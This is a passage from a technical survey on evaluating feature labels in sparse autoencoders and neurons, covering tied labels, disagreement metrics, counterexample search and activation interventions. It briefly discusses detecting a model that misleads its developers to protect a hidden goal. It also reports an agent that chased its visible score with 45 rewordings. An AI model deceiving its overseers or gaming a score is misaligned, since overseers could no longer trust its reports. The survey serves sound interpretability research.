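So a tied set with tolerance $2r$ contains the best candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$. If two labels' scores differ by less than $2r$, either label could be the better one. The table gives $2r$ for $\delta = 0.05$.

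| Candidates | 1,000 snippets | 10,000 snippets | 100,000 snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.146 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| 20,000 | 0.165 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

With four candidates and 1,000 snippets, the tolerance is about 0.10. D ("conversation between people") is 0.160 behind A and drops out, while B and C ("talk of secrets") stay. The result would be the same with 1,000 candidates. Because $K$ appears inside a logarithm, a long list reduces precision only slightly, which is a good reason to generate many candidates. With 20,000 candidates, the size of the larger of two word lists that Yan and colleagues used, D would narrowly stay in.

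This tolerance is very cautious. It requires about 2.5 million randomly sampled snippets to separate A from B, compared with about 20,000 by the coin-toss estimate in the previous section. This is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores, and the theorem treats each label separately, although labels scored on the same snippets share most of their errors. A tighter rule is to drop a label only if it trails the leader by more than, say, three times the square root of the number of snippets on which the two disagree. B trails A by 2 snippets, within its limit of 13, and C trails by 10, within its limit of 37. D trails by 160, and its limit is at most 63 because A and D disagree on at most 440 snippets. The tied set is again A, B and C.

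Either rule protects only against an unlucky draw of snippets, not against a source that is nearly all fiction. The theorem also assumes that the texts are independent random draws and that the candidates were fixed before scoring.

Other metrics need more data. For IoU, $n$ in the formula becomes the number of texts that are active or fit the label, since the others don't affect the score. If a feature is active on one text in 1,000, collecting 1,000 relevant texts could mean reading up to a million. Yan and colleagues simulated several metrics and found that accuracy stabilized fastest for both common and rare concepts. That is a weak reason to use accuracy for rarely active features, because even a label that fits no texts scores high on it.

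### Letting the test set vary

Yan and colleagues also propose a method that needs no tolerance, which they call Bootstrap Explanation. It works with any procedure that picks a winning concept from a list:

1. Draw a new test set from the original one, of the same size and with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling procedure on it and record the winner.
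3. Repeat this many times and count each concept's wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until they account for a chosen number of wins.

They tried it on neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 100 resamples and a threshold of 95 wins. They used two labelling procedures, Network Dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with images in which people have marked concepts, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. Network Dissection gave more concrete and more stable answers on ResNet-50. In a follow-up experiment, its most frequent concept won 79.2% of the runs on average, and about two concepts covered 90% of them. For CLIP-Dissect the figures were 66.9% and about three. But Network Dissection was much less stable on another image network, ConvNeXt-Base, where its top concept won only 27.8% of the runs and it took seven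 concepts to cover 90%.

Resampling is cheap because the activations need computing only once. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the right concept is on the list, and that its true score beats every other by at least some fixed margin. Then the set contains it with at least a certain probability, and this lower limit improves with a larger test set or a wider margin. In a tie, there is hardly any margin. For accuracy, the theory puts the chance that one run picks the wrong winner at no more than

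$$p = 2K e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin. With four candidates and 1,000 snippets, a margin of 0.160 gives about 0.00002. A margin of 0.002, the gap between A and B, gives about 8, and since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same original inputs and share whatever is unusual about them.

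The win counts are still informative. In the invented example, B would outscore A in roughly three resamples out of ten and C in about two, so a threshold of 95 wins would put all three in the set. But the method can miss a tied label. If a label leads to the same answers as A on every snippet except one, which it gets wrong, it can't outscore A in any resample. It may therefore never enter the set, even though it scores only 0.001 lower and could disagree with A on every text outside the test. Paraphrases are also a problem, because they split the wins between them. The tolerance method is safer for finding rivals to test further.

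### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Once there is a tied set, the next step is to measure how much its members disagree. Marx and colleagues define two measures relative to a reference model, which for labels would be the one a researcher planned to report. Write $\ell(x)$ for the judge's yes or no about text $x$ when it has label $\ell$, and $\ell_0$ for the reference label. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change after a switch to one other label in the tied set $T$:

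$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{\ell \in T} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\ell(x_i) \ne \ell_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of texts for which at least one label in the set gives a different answer from the reference:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\ell \in T} \mathbb{1}[\ell(x_i) \ne \ell_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy and can be much larger, because different labels may disagree with the reference on different texts. In the COMPAS example above, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity at a tolerance of 1 percentage point ranged from 4% to 53%.

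In the invented example, with A as the reference, B gives a different answer on 20 snippets and C on 150, so discrepancy is 15%. Ambiguity is between 15% and 17%, depending on how many of the 20 snippets are also among the 150. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the reference model's error plus the tolerance, here 2 × 0.14 + 0.01, or 29%. A more accurate reference label lowers this limit on test-set disagreement.

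On transcripts of lies outside fiction, by contrast, discrepancy and ambiguity are both 100% if A always predicts that the feature is active and B never does. The 29% limit doesn't apply there, because it was calculated from A's error on the snippets, and A's error on the transcripts is unknown. The figures are only useful if they are reported with the kind of text they come from.

Even within one dataset, an average can hide a group with far more disagreement. On COMPAS data about violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. For labels, calculating both measures separately for each kind of text, such as fiction, business correspondence or code, would guard against missing any similar differences.

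The measures also depend on the tolerance, and Marx and colleagues recommend showing how they change with it instead of picking one value. In the example, a tolerance of 0.001 includes only A, so there is no disagreement. Raising it to 0.005 adds B, and ambiguity is 2%. Raising it to 0.010 adds C, and ambiguity rises to at least 15%.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement than the COMPAS figures might suggest. The study used records from prisons in Catalonia to build 78 simple scoring models, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off between the two predictions. However,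 the weights the models gave each variable varied widely.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced disagreement, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and could not lower someone's risk score because of an unfavourable fact. Their solver also found only some of the qualifying models, so the true level of disagreement may be higher. Still, the result shows that knowing there are many equally accurate models is not enough to work out how often they conflict.

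Average agreement, the measure behind the 91%, is easy to calculate for labels, but it can be misleading. On the 1,000 snippets, A and B agree 98% of the time, A and C 85%, and B and C between 83% and 87%, so the average is about 89%. Adding ten paraphrases of A would raise the average without resolving any disagreement among the original three labels. Ambiguity and discrepancy would stay the same, since both depend on the labels that disagree most.

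### Disagreement on a single text

Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate a conflict. If the judge gives a 51% chance that the feature is active under one label and 49% under another, the answers differ but the predictions are nearly the same. Hsu and Calmon designed Rashomon Capacity to take this into account. It applies to one input at a time. Let $p_\ell(x)$ be the judge's probabilities for "active" and "inactive" under label $\ell$. Then

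$$m(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim P}\, D_{KL}\big(p_\ell(x) \,\|\, q\big)$$

Here $P$ is a set of weights on the labels and $q$ is a compromise prediction. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. For given weights, the formula finds the compromise that is closest to the labels' predictions on average. It then chooses the weights that make even this best compromise as bad as possible. (In information theory, $C(x)$ is the capacity of a noisy channel, hence the name.)

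With two possible outcomes, the capacity runs from 1, when all labels give the same probabilities, to 2, when one label gives the feature a 100% chance of being active and another gives it 0%. It is almost exactly 1 for predictions of 51% and 49%, and only about 1.44 for predictions of 90% and 10%. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when predictions differ a lot, so it is best to show the probabilities next to it.

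Hsu and Calmon also prove that a set of models no larger than the number of possible outcomes can account for all the disagreement on one input. For a feature that is either active or inactive, the two labels that give the highest and lowest probabilities of activation are enough. Different texts may need different pairs, but the total can still be small. Starting from 163 networks trained on the COMPAS data, Hsu and Calmon repeatedly selected the one that raised average capacity most, and ten networks reproduced most of the variation. The same procedure could shorten a long list of tied labels before more demanding tests. However, they warn that any estimate from part of a Rashomon set is too low, and the ten networks can only reproduce disagreement that was already present among the 163.

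### Explanations of equally accurate models

Ambiguity, discrepancy and capacity all compare predictions, but two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, as in Breiman's original examples. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed studying a variable's importance across a whole class of accurate models instead of in a single model. Since then, many researchers have compared explanations within Rashomon sets, and Ganesh and colleagues list several studies in which accurate models disagree about which variables matter.

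Some of this disagreement disappears with more data. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained accurate models on five public datasets, including medical and credit records. They explained the models with SHAP, which assigns each input variable a share of the prediction. The explanations varied a great deal with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number of examples grew.

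Li simulates credit scores from four variables with a simple formula, so the correct ranking of the variables is known. Li then uses SHAP to explain five kinds of model that all predict the scores well. All five explanations correctly rank the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second. They disagree about which of the other two variables comes third, but the true values for those two are nearly equal (25 and 24). This disagreement is much less serious than the conflict between A and B.

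Disagreement can also come from the method that writes the explanations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) compared 16 accurate models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. With SHAP, two models had different most important variables in 10% to 12% of cases. With LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, this happened in 3% of cases or fewer for the same models.

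Spieker and colleagues then checked whether the disagreements were real. If one model really relies more on income and another on location, changing the income should affect the first model's prediction more than the second's, and changing the location should do the opposite. Under SHAP, 66% to 76% of the disagreements failed this check. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the explainer often produces such differences itself. They also caution that LIME's near-unanimity may be an artefact, since LIME could be selecting the same variable regardless of the model.

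Both possibilities also apply to feature labels. Two explainer models may describe the same feature differently because they tend to write labels differently, which makes a tied set look more varied than the evidence warrants. If they share a tendency, such as never mentioning whether a text is fiction, the set may contain A and a dozen paraphrases of it but not B. A researcher can look for this by checking which explainer wrote each label.

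### A Rashomon set of text explanations

Li goes further and tries to define a Rashomon set whose members are explanations in ordinary language. An explanation belongs to it if it meets two conditions. A model that receives the explanation as part of its input must predict almost as well as the best model, and the explanation must be close to the ground-truth explanation. In symbols,

$$R_{\text{explanation}} = \{E : d(E, E_S) \le \theta,\; f_E \in R_{\text{set}}\}$$

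where $E_S$ is the ground-truth explanation, $d$ measures the distance from it, and $f_E$ is the model that uses explanation $E$.

In the credit example, Li wrote the formula that produced the data, so the distance is easy to interpret. SAE features come with no such formula, and a researcher who knew a feature's true description wouldn't need to list rivals to it. The definition also requires every member to be close to the truth when $\theta$ is small, so two incompatible explanations can't both belong, even if they predict the feature's activations equally well.

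Li's proof that the set is not empty assumes that an explanation far from the truth cannot lead to near-optimal predictions by accident. That assumption may be reasonable for some tables of data, but it fails in the invented example. If A is the true description, B is badly wrong about lies outside fiction but still scores 0.858 on the 1,000 snippets.

Building the tied set in this section requires only scores and no ground truth, so a label's membership in the set is no evidence that it is close to the truth. Every label in the set may be wrong.

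## Finding inputs on which the explanations disagree

To narrow down a set of tied explanations, a researcher needs texts on which they predict different things. In the invented example, the judge gives the same answer for A ("someone is deceiving another person") and B ("a character in a story or game hides the truth") on 980 of the 1,000 snippets, so those snippets can't help the researcher choose between them. A fraudulent invoice would be a useful test because it fits A but not B.

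Random samples contain few texts on which the explanations disagree. For each feature, van der Ben and colleagues' scoring runs used ten random sentences on which the feature was inactive. If two labels disagree on 2% of texts, a random sample of ten will include a text on which they disagree only about 18% of the time. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, or about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain an active one only about 10% of the time, so it usually couldn't test any label for this feature. Adding some activating texts helps, but if they all mention Socrates, the label "Socrates" will get a perfect score.

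### How much one result is worth

Suppose that the right label matches the feature on 85% of disagreement inputs. Exactly one of two labels matches on each such input, so the wrong label matches on the other 15%. A match for A is then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely if A is the right label as if B is. By Bayes' theorem, each match for A multiplies the odds in its favour by 5.7, and each match for B divides them by 5.7. After $n_A$ matches for A and $n_B$ for B,

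$$\text{odds of A over B} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{n_A - n_B}$$

If the labels start at even odds, a lead of three results for A raises the odds in its favor to about 182 to 1. The right label's lead grows by an average of 0.7 results per disagreement input, so reaching a lead of three takes about four such inputs. A researcher drawing snippets at random would need about 200 to find that many. Someone who keeps testing until one label leads by three will pick the wrong one about once in 183 cases.

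The calculation depends on the assumed figure of 85%. A is right on 86% of the snippets, but disagreement inputs are often borderline cases, where even the right label may do worse. At 70%, each result multiplies the odds by only 2.3, and it takes six net results to reach 161 to 1. The calculation also treats the results as independent, but testing ten copies of one invoice with different names gives closer to one independent result than to ten.

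### When neither label does well

The figure of 182 to 1 compares A only with B, and both may be wrong. A simple way to allow for this is to add a third hypothesis, under which each label has a 50% chance of matching on each disagreement input.

| Matches for A and B | A against B | A against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 182 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 and 7 | 182 to 1 | 1 to 23 |
| 11 and 9 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 148 |
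| 9 and 1 | about 1 million to 1 | 36 to 1 |

Three matches out of three strongly favor A over B, but a fair coin lands heads three times in a row fairly often. A split of 10 to 7 gives the same odds for A over B as three out of three, even though the feature matches A only slightly more often than B. The original snippets split 11 to 9, which would look like decent evidence for A without the third hypothesis.

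Both labels can also be wrong when the results consistently favor one of them. If the feature responds to business correspondence, it will be active on every fraudulent invoice, and A will appear correct every time. A matched control, an honest invoice that is otherwise the same, can reveal this error. A and B both imply that the feature will be inactive on the honest invoice, so activity there would count against both.

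### The procedure

1. Write disagreement inputs, or retrieve them by having the judge read a large corpus with each label and keeping the texts on which its answers differ. Add matched controls.
2. Record the judge's answers, and decide how strong an activation counts as active, before running the model.
3. Run the model on the texts and read off the feature's activations.
4. Update the odds, including the odds that neither label is right.
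5. Drop the labels that have clearly lost, and revise the rest if they did badly.
6. Repeat with fresh inputs.

Fixing the predictions in advance is important because labels are vague. If a feature labeled "deception" fires on a poker bluff, a researcher can easily decide afterward that the label included bluffing.

A language model asked for a lie outside fiction may write a short scene with named characters. That reads like fiction, so A and B no longer disagree about it. Real documents, such as emails from a fraud case, avoid this problem. The input also needs to show that someone is lying. A fake invoice looks just like a real one, so the text should include something like an earlier message in which the sender admits that the goods don't exist.

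### Counterexamples in published work

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, replace random inactive sentences with inactive sentences that are close in meaning to the activating ones. These expose overly broad labels better than random sentences do, and the paper describes such labels as a common fault of automatic labelling. A close counterexample tests a single label, but it separates two labels only if they make different predictions about it.

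Texts that fit a label can also fail to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as third-person singular verbs. Texts generated from that label did not activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and two texts based on this description activated it more strongly than the strongest example on Neuronpedia.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by picking features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But such solutions also contain typical words such as "wait" and "let", so the features could be responding to those. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and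 colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation. For each feature, they inserted a few of its strongest trigger words into ordinary text, which should have had little effect if the feature tracked reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although these figures include features with only a small rise.

They then examined 248 of the features that passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote two kinds of counterexample for each. Some were ordinary texts in the style of a solution, such as a complaint beginning "Okay, the biggest issue" about a noisy coffee machine. Others were real solutions, reworded to avoid the usual phrases. An ordinary text counted as a counterexample only if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original solutions, and a reworded solution counted only if the activation stayed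 below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

This is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features tracks reasoning exactly, but weaker evidence against the claim that any tracks it approximately. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Even a label that was right on 95% of new texts could have failed. Estimating the relative odds of "reasoning" and "typical words" would require counting the matches for each on a set of texts chosen in advance.

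### Agents that test their own labels

Several groups have used agents to do this kind of testing. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents which form hypotheses and test them on new texts predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to be active on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism.

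*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four candidate labels per feature. GPT-5 writes texts to test each label, looks at the activations, and accepts, rejects or revises the label. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Both labels fit every text containing "can't", so only a text with a different negative contraction could distinguish them.

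Han and colleagues compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three language models. They measured how well each label predicted activations on existing texts, and how often new sentences written from the label activated the feature strongly. In eight of the 12 layers, the two sets of labels were within 0.05 of each other on prediction, but the share of new sentences that strongly activated the feature was 0.11 to 0.50 higher for the agent's labels. Labels that nearly tie on existing texts can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are for producing new ones. However, the second test favours narrow labels, because sentences written from a label that names one reliable trigger will activate the feature every time, even if the label misses everything else that activates it.

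*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests each candidate label with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, then ranks the labels on seven measures. If labels with different meanings end up with similar support, the system reports all of them. For one feature, it kept both "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies", a tie that a single label would have hidden. The system treats the tie as a sign that the feature has several meanings, but it could also mean that the texts weren't good enough to separate the labels.

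The evidence that revision improves labels is less convincing. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote the labels. However, the ranking included up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

### Several concepts for one feature

Inputs on which the labels disagree may support each label about equally often, because each describes part of what the feature responds to. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allow for this by giving each feature five labels. They collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and ask a language model to label each group. To score a label, they generate ten texts that fit it and estimate the probability that the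 feature is more active on one of these than on a random text.

For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the older one-label method. But the average over all five labels was only 0.65, so the advantage comes from picking the best one afterwards. On SAE features, the best of five had no such advantage. It scored 0.57 and 0.54 on two sets of SAEs, against 0.57 and 0.58 for a one-label method.

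Kopf and colleagues' method gives five labels even to a feature with a single meaning. In one case, all five were about time in different contexts. They therefore measure how similar the labels are, and this measure broadly agreed with seven people's ratings of eight features. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the number of meanings vary, and found about 2 to 5.5 per neuron on average. Revising the label for each meaning raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, with little further gain after five rounds.

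A description with enough parts can fit almost any collection of texts, so each part needs its own test. If the proposed description is "lies, or confidential business", the researcher should test the feature on lies unrelated to business and on confidential deals in which nobody lies. If the feature is active on only one of these, the researcher should drop the part of the description that covers the other.

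### When human experts score below the automatic labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that runs experiments to label features, and compared it with Delphi, a widely used software library that writes labels in a single step from activating texts. They also asked experts in mechanistic interpretability to label the same 27 features of the language model Gemma-2-2B by hand, using tools for testing prompts and changing activations.

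| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Features with the best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |

The agent could see its score while it worked, which may partly explain why it did no better than Delphi. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in a row for a gain of 2%, without running any more experiments. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

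The experts' low scores are more surprising. Their label for one feature covered the phrases "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detection. Delphi's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. A judge that applied both labels correctly would have produced similar scores, unless the inactive texts were full of the two extra phrases. The judge (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model) probably had trouble with the longer description. Detection also doesn't measure how well a label describes a feature's role in the output. Another of the experts' labels, which described the kind of word that the feature predicts next, scored 55% against 85.5% for Delphi's.

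So the score misses some kinds of quality, but the experts' labels weren't necessarily better overall. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own five criteria, which the experts had written their labels to meet. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote all the automatic labels, so they may have been easier for it to apply than the experts' labels.

They suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because some SAE features have no clean description. That may be true, but the experts' scores are poor evidence for it. If all three methods were close to a ceiling, their scores would be similar, but the experts were more than 20 percentage points behind on detection.

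An input on which the two labels disagree could settle the "so far" case without relying on the judge. For example, the experts' label clearly covers "the largest study to date", while Delphi's doesn't. If the feature is active on several such texts, the experts' label is more complete, regardless of its detection score.

### One label for many features

A label can fit several features equally well and so fail to identify any one of them. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The 722 hand-labelled features in McCann's study have only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other, including 101 labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven.

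The collection pools features from two language models and many layers, which raises these figures. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 locations, and a model could well represent plurals at each of them. Many of the labels also concern the grammar of nouns and verbs, so the sample isn't typical of a whole dictionary. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, not 722, so the percentages are slightly uncertain.) Still, pooling can't explain all of the reuse, because ten features labeled "she" come from a single location, as do nine labeled "he".

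A detection score can't reveal a collision, since "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for every one of the 101 features. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$, find the $k$ other features whose activity overlaps with it most. For each neighbour $g$, sample pairs of texts, where $t^+$ activates only $f$ and $t^-$ activates only $g$. The judge reads the label of $f$ and gives a probability $J$ that each text activates the feature. The score is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

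$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours and four pairs for each takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The paper gives pseudocode for the method but doesn't run it, so it doesn't show how typical labels would score or how much the choice of neighbours matters.

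McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would be easy to game, because changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" for half of the features with that label would roughly double their adjusted scores without making the labels any more informative.

A good label can still get a low discrimination score. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were more redundant than others, meaning that another feature had nearly the same direction. If two features are near-duplicates, it may be correct to give them the same label.

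The text pairs also help to choose between tied labels. If a neighbour of the invented feature is active on texts about confidential deals but the feature itself is not, those texts count against C ("talk of secrets").

### Where disagreement inputs run out

Some labels predict the same activations on every text that a researcher can produce. For example, A and "someone is deceiving another person, and this makes the model more cautious" differ only in what they imply about the activation's effect on the model's output. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by changing the activation inside the model.

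In other cases, the labels disagree only on inputs that nobody can produce on demand. Suppose one label is "the model is misleading its developers to protect a hidden goal" and the other is "the model is playing a deceptive role". Researchers can instruct a model to lie, or they can give it a transcript they wrote in which an AI deceives its developers. But the model is then following instructions or reading a script, so the feature's activity fits the "deceptive role" label and is little evidence for the "hidden goal" label.

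Deciding between the two labels requires a real case of hidden strategic deception. Even if some existing transcripts contain one, researchers would have to identify those transcripts before counting the results for either label. Testing another hundred instructed lies would show more precisely how the feature behaves on them, but researchers would still be assuming that it behaves the same way when a model deceives for its own reasons.

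## Testing explanations by changing the model's activations

Someone who labels a feature "deception" could mean that the feature is active on texts about deception, that it changes the model's output in a particular way, or that the model uses it to work out its own answers. Comparing predictions with activations tests only the first claim.

| Claim | In the invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
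| What activates the feature | It is active when someone is deceiving another person | Compare the label's predictions with activations on new texts |
| What the feature does to the output | Amplifying it makes the model write more cautiously | Change the activation and read what the model writes |
| What role it plays in the model's computation | The model warns a user about a fraudulent invoice partly because the feature is active | Change the activation to values that occur naturally, while the model is doing this, and look for other routes to the same output |

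Lamsiyah and colleagues use the example of sentiment to separate three claims about a feature, each of which needs its own test. The feature may predict whether a text is positive, it may let researchers make the output more positive, or it may be part of how the model judges a review.

Labels that tie on activating texts can easily differ on other texts. But labels that differ only in the effect they describe, such as making the model more cautious or making it write about lies, tie on every text. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while the feature's effect depends on its direction $d_i$, which the SAE adds to the activation and later layers use. Replacing $d_i$ with a completely different direction and keeping the encoder would leave every detection score the same.

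Interventions are less useful for the tie between A ("someone is deceiving another person") and B ("a character in a story or game hides the truth"). If B is right, the feature is already inactive on a fraudulent invoice, so switching it off there changes nothing, and reading the activation would have been enough to tell A from B. Amplifying the feature helps only if the researcher assumes that a feature promotes what it responds to. Liu, Li and colleagues' study suggests that this assumption often fails, since 70.7% of features had different input and output descriptions.

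### Ablation, steering and patching

Let $c$ be the value that a researcher wants the feature to have. The edit moves the activation along the feature's direction and leaves everything else alone:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

In ablation, $c$ is usually zero, which removes the feature's contribution. In steering, $c$ is a high value that amplifies the feature. In patching, $c$ is the feature's value on another text, such as an honest invoice.

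The formula changes $x$ itself, not the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Replacing $x$ with an edited $\hat{x}$ would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which could itself change the model's output.

Paulo and colleagues turned steering into a score for labels. The model writes some text with the edit and some without it. A judge reads both, and the intervention score measures how much more probable the label becomes after the judge reads the edited text:

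$$S(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\ell \mid \text{text with the edit}) - \log p(\ell \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the edit typically makes the label about 2.7 times as probable. Scores are comparable only between edits of equal strength, because a strong enough edit makes the model produce the same few words every time, and such output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit.

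One feature of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, fuzzing scores and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, which suggests that some features with poor labels have a simple effect that nobody looked for. Fuzzing rated labels written from activating texts, while the intervention scores rated labels written from the model's outputs after intervention, so the correlation doesn't mean that a label good at predicting activations is bad at predicting effects.

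### From Dallas to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used interventions to test two explanations that predict the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes "Austin" when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from the words in the sentence straight to Austin.

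The researchers traced which features influenced the answer and grouped features with related meanings under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They fixed the labels before changing any activations. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

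They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this result, so it can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both kinds of reasoning in this example.

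The swap is only a loose test of the label "Texas". If the same features also responded to cowboys, the answer would probably still have changed to Sacramento. Finding out what else activates the features requires measuring their activations on more texts rather than making more edits.

A bigger limit is that the features belong to a substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a network with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's neurons. It reproduces Haiku's activations imperfectly, so they add error terms that nobody can interpret, and it uses Haiku's own attention patterns (which determine how information moves between tokens). They made the edits in Haiku itself, so Haiku's output did change to "Sacramento". But their account of which features led to that output is still a hypothesis, and some of the links it describes may exist only in the substitute.

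Some checks are also weaker than they look, because the editing method guarantees that one feature's direct effects on another in the earlier layers will match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the final output. They also chose to present successful cases, and estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Labels that fit the inputs but not the effects

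Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether labels predict effects, with discouraging results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they examined the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fit its label, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fit the label.

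Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For example, a researcher could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give certain neurons the values they had when the prompt mentioned 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made swaps like this on tasks including converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. For each task, they chose neurons with high-scoring labels about the relevant concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones, but swapping neurons with labels about numbers had somewhat more.

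Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. So the failure is probably due in part to the labels, which did not describe the activations very well. Testing single neurons may also have contributed, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show that a label can accurately describe the inputs that activate a feature but miss the feature's effect on the model's output. One feature is active on texts about competitive bids and makes the word "war" more likely, as in "bidding war". An explainer model given only the activating texts produces a label about bidding, while one given only the promoted words produces a label about war.

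Two methods were used to write labels based on a feature's effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, to find the tokens the feature directly promotes. The other amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens change most. Two tests compared these labels with ordinary ones. In the input test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of texts, one written while the feature was amplified and two written while random features were amplified, and must pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would succeed 33.3% of the time.

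The table gives pass rates in percent, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds to, and the MLP layers contain the neurons.

| Features | Label from activating texts | Label from amplified tokens | Label from all three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
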